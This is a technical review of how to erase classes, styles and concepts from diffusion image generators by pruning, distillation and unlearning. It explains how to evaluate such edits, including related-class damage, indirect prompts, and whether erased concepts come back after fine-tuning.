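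It is also unclear how much the choice of channels contributed. Tai and colleagues did not test ordinary pruning followed by their third stage on a diffusion transformer, which would have isolated the effect of the score. By their published settings for ImageNet, that stage takes roughly 5,000 ordinary training steps for each forgetting step, and forgetting is active for only 12,000 of the 30,000 steps, so there would be just two or three forgetting steps. If those are enough to turn a class into noise, the pruning may have contributed little.

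The forgetting steps also need a limit. On CIFAR-10, Tai and colleagues stop them once the error on the forget set passes a threshold. Without this rule, the FID gap from the retrained model grew from 0.04 to 8.41 when they erased horses and from 0.13 to 6.64 when they erased cats.

### Why one task can undo the other

Unlearning a class before pruning failed on DiT-XL/2 because fine-tuning after pruning restored the class, as it can in a classifier. Unlike a classifier, a generator trained only on the other classes is not penalized for still generating the erased one. On CIFAR-10 the class did not return, perhaps because the fine-tuning was more than three times as long and the model was much smaller.

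If the network is pruned before the class is erased, the erased class does not return, but the model generates the other classes less well. A pruned network has fewer spare components, so erasing one class is more likely to damage components that other classes depend on, and there is no long fine-tuning afterward to repair the damage.

Distillation can also bring a concept back. Shirkavand and colleagues used APTP to prune Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 80% of its original computation, then trained the smaller model to match the original's predictions and internal activations. The smaller model could still generate concepts that were missing from the fine-tuning images. It had learned them from the original model, so removing unwanted images from the fine-tuning data is not enough to remove a concept.

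Their solution is to fine-tune and suppress the concept together, as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation is a constraint on another. With $\ell_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuning loss, $c$ for the concept, $a$ for its anchor and $\theta_o$ for the original weights, they look for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t\mid a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min\ell_{\text{ft}} .$$

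The goal is to find, among pruned models that fit the fine-tuning data equally well, the one whose response to the concept is closest to the original model's response to the anchor. The method replaces the fine-tuning constraint with a penalty, $\lambda\,(\ell_{\text{ft}}(\theta)-\ell_{\text{ft}}(\vartheta))$, where $\vartheta$ are weights trained on the fine-tuning loss alone. It takes 20 fine-tuning steps for every suppression step, for 20,000 steps in all, with $\lambda=100$.

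The term $\ell_{\text{ft}}(\vartheta)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it has no effect on the gradient for $\theta$. If $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ are separate weights, $\theta$ is trained on the sum of the suppression loss and $\lambda$ times the fine-tuning loss. If they are the same weights, which Shirkavand and colleagues allow, the method alternates between suppression and fine-tuning. In both cases, neither task runs for long without correction from the other.

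The table compares this with doing the tasks in sequence. Style similarity is for Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, relative to the pruned model before suppression, and the attack uses prompts designed to bring nudity back. For both, lower is better. The FIDs are on ordinary COCO captions:

| Procedure | Style similarity | FID | Attack success (nudity) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil only | 100.0 | 22.2 | | |
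| Distil, then ConceptPrune | 53.2 | 27.9 | 54.9% | 29.6 |
| Distil, then ESD | 61.5 | 30.4 | 62.7% | 32.5 |
| ESD, then distil | | | 59.8% | 39.1 |
| Both together, with ESD | 39.0 | 22.2 | 57.0% | 26.8 |
| Distil, then AdvUnlearn | | | 36.6% | 36.2 |
| Both together, with AdvUnlearn | | | 32.4% | 26.9 |

Combining the tasks preserves quality much better than doing them one after the other, in either order. The gain in suppression is large for styles but small for nudity, where the choice of unlearning method matters more. In the "ESD, then distil" row, nudity didn't return as golden retrievers did in DiT-XL/2, presumably because the small model learned from the edited model. But the small model also inherited the edited model's lower quality.

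Even the best of these models has a clearly worse FID than the unpruned one, which scores 15.1. Shirkavand and colleagues tested styles and nudity but no object classes, and their pruning does not depend on the concept to be removed. Tai and colleagues applied the bilevel method to object classes in their CIFAR-10 model. A classifier still recognised the erased class in 5.9% of pictures, compared with 1.7% for PruneForget. However, they left out the matching of internal activations, because the pruned layers differed in width from the original ones, and they trained the bilevel method for 20,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for PruneForget.

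## Checking that the class is gone and the rest remains

Anyone evaluating an edited generator can start with the quick checks and run the slower ones only if the model passes. They should also run the unedited model with the same prompts and random seeds, because if it could hardly draw the class, the edited model's failure to draw it is weak evidence that the edit worked.

| Check, in order | Failure it reveals |
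|---|---|
| Outside classifier on the erased class | The model still draws the class |
| Same classifier on each kept class | Other classes have disappeared |
| Close relatives of the erased class | Nearby damage that distant classes don't show |
| FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions | Pictures in general look worse or no longer match their prompts |
| Prompts that imply the class without naming it | The model has lost the name but not the class |
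| Comparison with a retrained model | The edit removed too much or too little |

### The erased class

A low forgetting accuracy is weak evidence if the sample is small. If a classifier finds the class in none of 100 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it finds none in 500, that limit drops to about 0.6%.

The classifier also has to work on generated pictures. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, tested a style classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. It recognised the requested style in only 57% of pictures from a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on the same collection. With that classifier, 43% of the pictures would count as "forgotten" before anyone edited the model.

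Looking at the pictures also helps. When ESD erases an object, the model often produces textures that resemble waves or leaves, and the classifier in Zhang, Fan and colleagues' tests labelled most of them "Sea" or "Trees". As a result, ESD seemed to do badly at erasing "Sea".

Measuring how much the pictures changed can't replace checking them with a classifier. Zhao and colleagues computed the FID between pictures of the erased class before and after several edits. Two edits had almost the same FID, about 259, but one left 9.4% of the pictures recognisable and the other 1.9%.

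### The kept classes and the combined score

In *Forget-It-All*'s five-class test, the joined ConceptPrune masks had a forgetting accuracy of 2.7% and a preserving accuracy of 52.4%. The harmonic mean of forgetting and preserving is then

$$\frac{2\times 52.4\times(100-2.7)}{52.4+(100-2.7)}=68.1 .$$

For Forget-It-All's own masks, with 2.1% and 76.7%, the result is

$$\frac{2\times 76.7\times(100-2.1)}{76.7+(100-2.1)}=86.0 .$$

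This ranking is clear because Forget-It-All did better on both measures. The table also includes ESD and SPM, two other methods tested in *Forget-It-All*. SPM trains small add-on modules. The last column gives the score that Zhao and colleagues use, which is preserving accuracy minus forgetting accuracy. This score is misleading when one method forgets better and another preserves better.

| Method | Forgetting accuracy | Preserving accuracy | Harmonic mean | Difference |
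|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-It-All | 2.1 | 76.7 | 86.0 | 74.6 |
| ESD | 26.6 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 45.6 |
| SPM | 37.0 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| ConceptPrune, joined masks | 2.7 | 52.4 | 68.1 | 49.7 |

SPM beats ConceptPrune on the harmonic mean, even though the classifier still recognises the erased classes in more than a third of SPM's pictures. Ranking the methods by the difference instead puts ConceptPrune ahead of both SPM and ESD. Someone who has to remove a class for legal reasons can't use SPM's edit. It makes more sense to set a limit on forgetting accuracy first, then compare the preserving accuracy of the methods that meet it.

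Preserving accuracy is an average over the kept classes, so it can hide the loss of a whole class. ConceptPrune averages 52.4%, with 84.0% on French horns and 22.5% on gas pumps. If an edit left four of the five kept classes at 96% and the fifth at zero, its average would still be 76.8%. With a forgetting accuracy of 2.1%, it would score 86.1, slightly above Forget-It-All, whose worst kept class is at 67.9%.

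The more kept classes there are, the more easily an average hides the loss of one. If a model scores 90% on each of 99 kept classes and then loses one completely, the average falls by only 0.9 points. A report on an edit should therefore give the average, the lowest score among the kept classes, and the largest fall in any kept class from the unedited model.

### UnlearnCanvas

UnlearnCanvas tests whether erasing an object damages styles and whether erasing a style damages objects. Zhang, Fan and colleagues collected 20 photographs for each of 20 objects and had a commercial service render every photograph in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained classifiers for objects and styles. Because the styles are so consistent, the style classifier correctly identified the style of 98% of the fine-tuned model's pictures.

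They compared nine methods. The table shows the results for erasing objects with four of them, in per cent. EraseDiff is a fine-tuning method:

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| EraseDiff | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |

If the test covered only objects, EraseDiff would score about as well as SalUn, and its loss of half the styles would go undetected. Zhang, Fan and colleagues conclude that damage across domains is harder to avoid than damage within the same domain. Their conclusion holds for eight of the nine methods when erasing objects, but only six when erasing styles.

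Erasing a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, shows how much an edit affects related concepts. ESD removed the target combinations in 91.4% of pictures, but the classifier then recognised only 4.9% of other objects in the same style and 14.7% of the same objects in other styles. On unrelated prompts, it still recognised 84.4%, so checking only those would have missed nearly all the damage.

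The benchmark's main weakness is that most of its objects are very different from each other, such as dogs and the sea, so it can't show whether erasing one breed of dog makes the model worse at generating another.

Other benchmarks cover more kinds of concept. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tests methods on 33 concepts, including celebrities, artists' styles, characters and types of unsafe content. It uses six criteria, and no method was best on all six. *eval-unlearn* (2026) runs different methods on the same base model, applies nine measures, and publishes the results and settings on a leaderboard. Shared settings matter because published figures for the same method can differ widely, as with ConceptPrune on parachutes.

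### Closely related classes

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises most benchmarks for focusing on how strongly a method erases a concept and hardly testing whether similar concepts remain. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, score related and unrelated concepts separately. One method they test, MACE, edits cross-attention and then fine-tunes. After it erased one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model still drew 83% of unrelated concepts recognisably but only 69% of related ones. Most other methods also preserved unrelated concepts better, but UCE preserved 65% of related concepts and only 39% of unrelated ones, so both groups need testing.

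To find the relatives, an engineer can ask a language model for candidates and rank them by how similarly the generator treats them. George and colleagues give the generator the same $K$ noisy inputs $x_k$, at time steps $t_k$, with two different prompts $a$ and $b$, and compare its noise predictions:

$$d(a,b)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_k,t_k\mid a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,t_k\mid b)\rVert^2 .$$

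The edit is likely to damage concepts with a small distance. The same paper's unlearning method uses the distance to choose both replacements for the erased concept and neighbours to protect. After ten removals, accuracy on related concepts was 74% with this distance and 61% with CLIP similarity.

The test set should also include some of the badly drawn concepts that Bui and colleagues found were damaged by almost any edit. These were "bell cote" and "oboe" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and "bell cote" and "projector" in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

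Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a larger benchmark, SEE, from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt names an object and can include one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Any of these attributes can be left out, which gives $4^3=64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They erased concepts with six methods, including UCE, ESD and MACE, and generated four pictures per prompt. Accuracy on concepts that should have stayed fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and the drop was largest for the concepts closest to the target. For example, after erasing "blue couch", none of the methods tested on that prompt could draw a blue chair.

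These losses are larger than those on Imagenette, where UCE kept 80.2% accuracy on the other nine classes. One reason may be that Imagenette's classes have little in common.

Two further tests focus on concepts that look alike. *ImageNet-Confuse5*, from *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026), has five groups of similar ImageNet classes and scores the erased and kept members of each group separately. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also covers concepts that usually appear in pairs and concepts that belong to a broader category. It found visible faults in images of concepts that were not erased.

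### General picture quality

FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions are good at detecting broad damage, such as the damage ConceptPrune does to Stable Diffusion 3, but not at detecting the loss of a few concepts.

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the FID on 30,000 COCO captions for eight methods, each used to erase ten concepts one at a time. The unedited model scored 13.2. SAFREE scored 22 to 28, and MACE scored 22.2 when it erased nudity. Every other score was between 12.7 and 15.9.

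UCE's FID was between 13.3 and 14.2, which suggests almost no damage. Yet in Saha and colleagues' tests, about a third of UCE's pictures failed to show a concept that should have stayed. The erased concepts were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a good FID can't replace the tests on kept and related classes.

### Prompts that imply the class

A user may ask for a class without using its exact name. In Saha and colleagues' benchmark, a successful edit for "car" should also remove "small car" and "red wooden car". A classifier still found the target in 23% to 34% of the pictures that edited models generated from such prompts. For instance, all the methods removed "bird", but the edited models still generated red birds.

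Broad categories were much harder to erase. After the methods had erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% before. An engineer removing a category therefore has to list its members and test each one.

*EMMA* (2025) uses indirect descriptions to test five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, styles, copyrighted characters and explicit content. It finds that the erased concept can still appear when a prompt only implies it. The edited models also often fail to draw similar concepts that should stay, so a method can erase too little and too much at once. Some of the methods made the model's gender and ethnic biases worse.

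Erasing a class can make an attribute meant for the erased object more likely to appear on another object. Saha and colleagues used prompts that asked for an erased object with an attribute next to a second object, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. The attribute moved to the second object in 35% of pictures before the edits and in 52% to 61% afterwards. A picture of a blue plant with no couch would pass a check that tests only for couches.

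### Comparison with a retrained model

Of these checks, only a model retrained without the class shows what the edited model should draw in place of that class. It can reveal that an edit went too far, as when Lee and colleagues' edited GAN drew noise instead of cats. It can also show that zero images of the class is the wrong target, since Tiwary and colleagues' retrained GAN still seemed to draw some cats.

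The comparison is practical for small models. Tai and colleagues made it for PruneForget on CIFAR-10, where retraining and then pruning took 4.6 days. For a text-to-image model, the computation needed for retraining is one obstacle. Another is finding every picture of the concept in the training data, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues point out can be difficult.

Without a retrained model, even the goal can be unclear. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles, such as Edvard Munch's. An engineer could test the same method on a small model and compare the result with a retrained version of that model. But the findings may not apply to a larger one, as PruneForget's differing results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggest.

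### Suppressed and deleted knowledge

A model can pass all these checks and still be able to generate the class. Lu and colleagues distinguish *guidance-based avoidance*, which steers the model away from a concept, from *destruction-based removal*, which destroys its ability to generate the concept.

To tell them apart, they tested edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. For the third column, the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO trains the model to withstand prompts designed to bring the concept back.

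| Method | Ordinary prompts | After a search for inputs that restore the concept | Finishing the unedited model's pictures | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, whole U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The five methods look almost equally good with ordinary prompts, but they differ on the other tests. The methods that remove a concept most thoroughly also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. This makes gradient ascent's low figures for the erased concept hard to interpret, since a model that draws only half of the unrelated concepts recognisably may fail to draw the erased one because of the same damage.

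The third column has a different weakness. After ten steps, the picture already has a coarse layout, and a model may need little knowledge of dogs to sharpen it. When the unedited model ran only five steps, UCE's figure fell to 42.7% and STEREO's to 3.2%.

The images the model generates in place of the removed class are another clue. As Lu and colleagues strengthened each edit, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent replacement, while ESD produced varied images like those the model generates without a prompt. They caution that this clue is not always reliable.

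Deleting weights does not always remove a concept permanently. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) partly restored concepts that pruning had removed, raising average accuracy on them from 8% to 54%.

### Later edits and harmless fine-tuning

Models often change again after an edit. George and colleagues erased ten concepts one after another, and most methods failed this test. After five removals, the model edited with MACE drew only 6% of related concepts and 3% of unrelated ones recognisably. Its forgetting score was still 94%, because a model that can draw almost nothing can't draw the erased concepts either. After ten removals, George and colleagues' own method kept 72% of related and 87% of unrelated concepts, with a forgetting score of 90%.

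Later removals can also bring back what earlier ones erased, as Zhang, Fan and colleagues saw when they erased six styles in sequence. With UCE, accuracy on kept content fell suddenly from 81.4% to 29.4% after the second style.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased automobiles, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen other objects. They also erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of others. The table shows how often the erased concepts were recognisable before and after fine-tuning:

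| Method | Objects, before | Objects, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SalUn | 83.1% | 91.3% | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

EraseDiff had removed the objects almost perfectly, but harmless fine-tuning brought them back completely. We can learn little about fine-tuning from SalUn's result for objects, because SalUn had not erased them properly before the fine-tuning. In a smaller test of MACE with ten celebrities, as few as 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 pictures brought back some of the celebrities.

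UCE was the most stable method here, but it was the easiest to reverse in Lu and colleagues' tests, so stability under fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is robust to fine-tuning because it edits the model directly and only in the cross-attention layers.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also use a linear model to argue that a concept returns whenever the gradients from fine-tuning overlap with the directions that represented it. Their bound measures this overlap by the smallest eigenvalue of $P_SP_CP_S$, where $P_S$ projects onto the directions of the gradients and $P_C$ onto those of the concept. That eigenvalue is zero unless both sets of directions span the whole space, so the bound as written guarantees nothing in practice, and the experiments are much stronger evidence.

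Anyone who expects users to fine-tune an edited model should fine-tune a copy on harmless images and repeat the checks, including those on kept classes. After fine-tuning, some of Suriyakumar and colleagues' models generated an automobile, the erased class, when prompted for an airplane. Testing only with automobile prompts would miss this fault.
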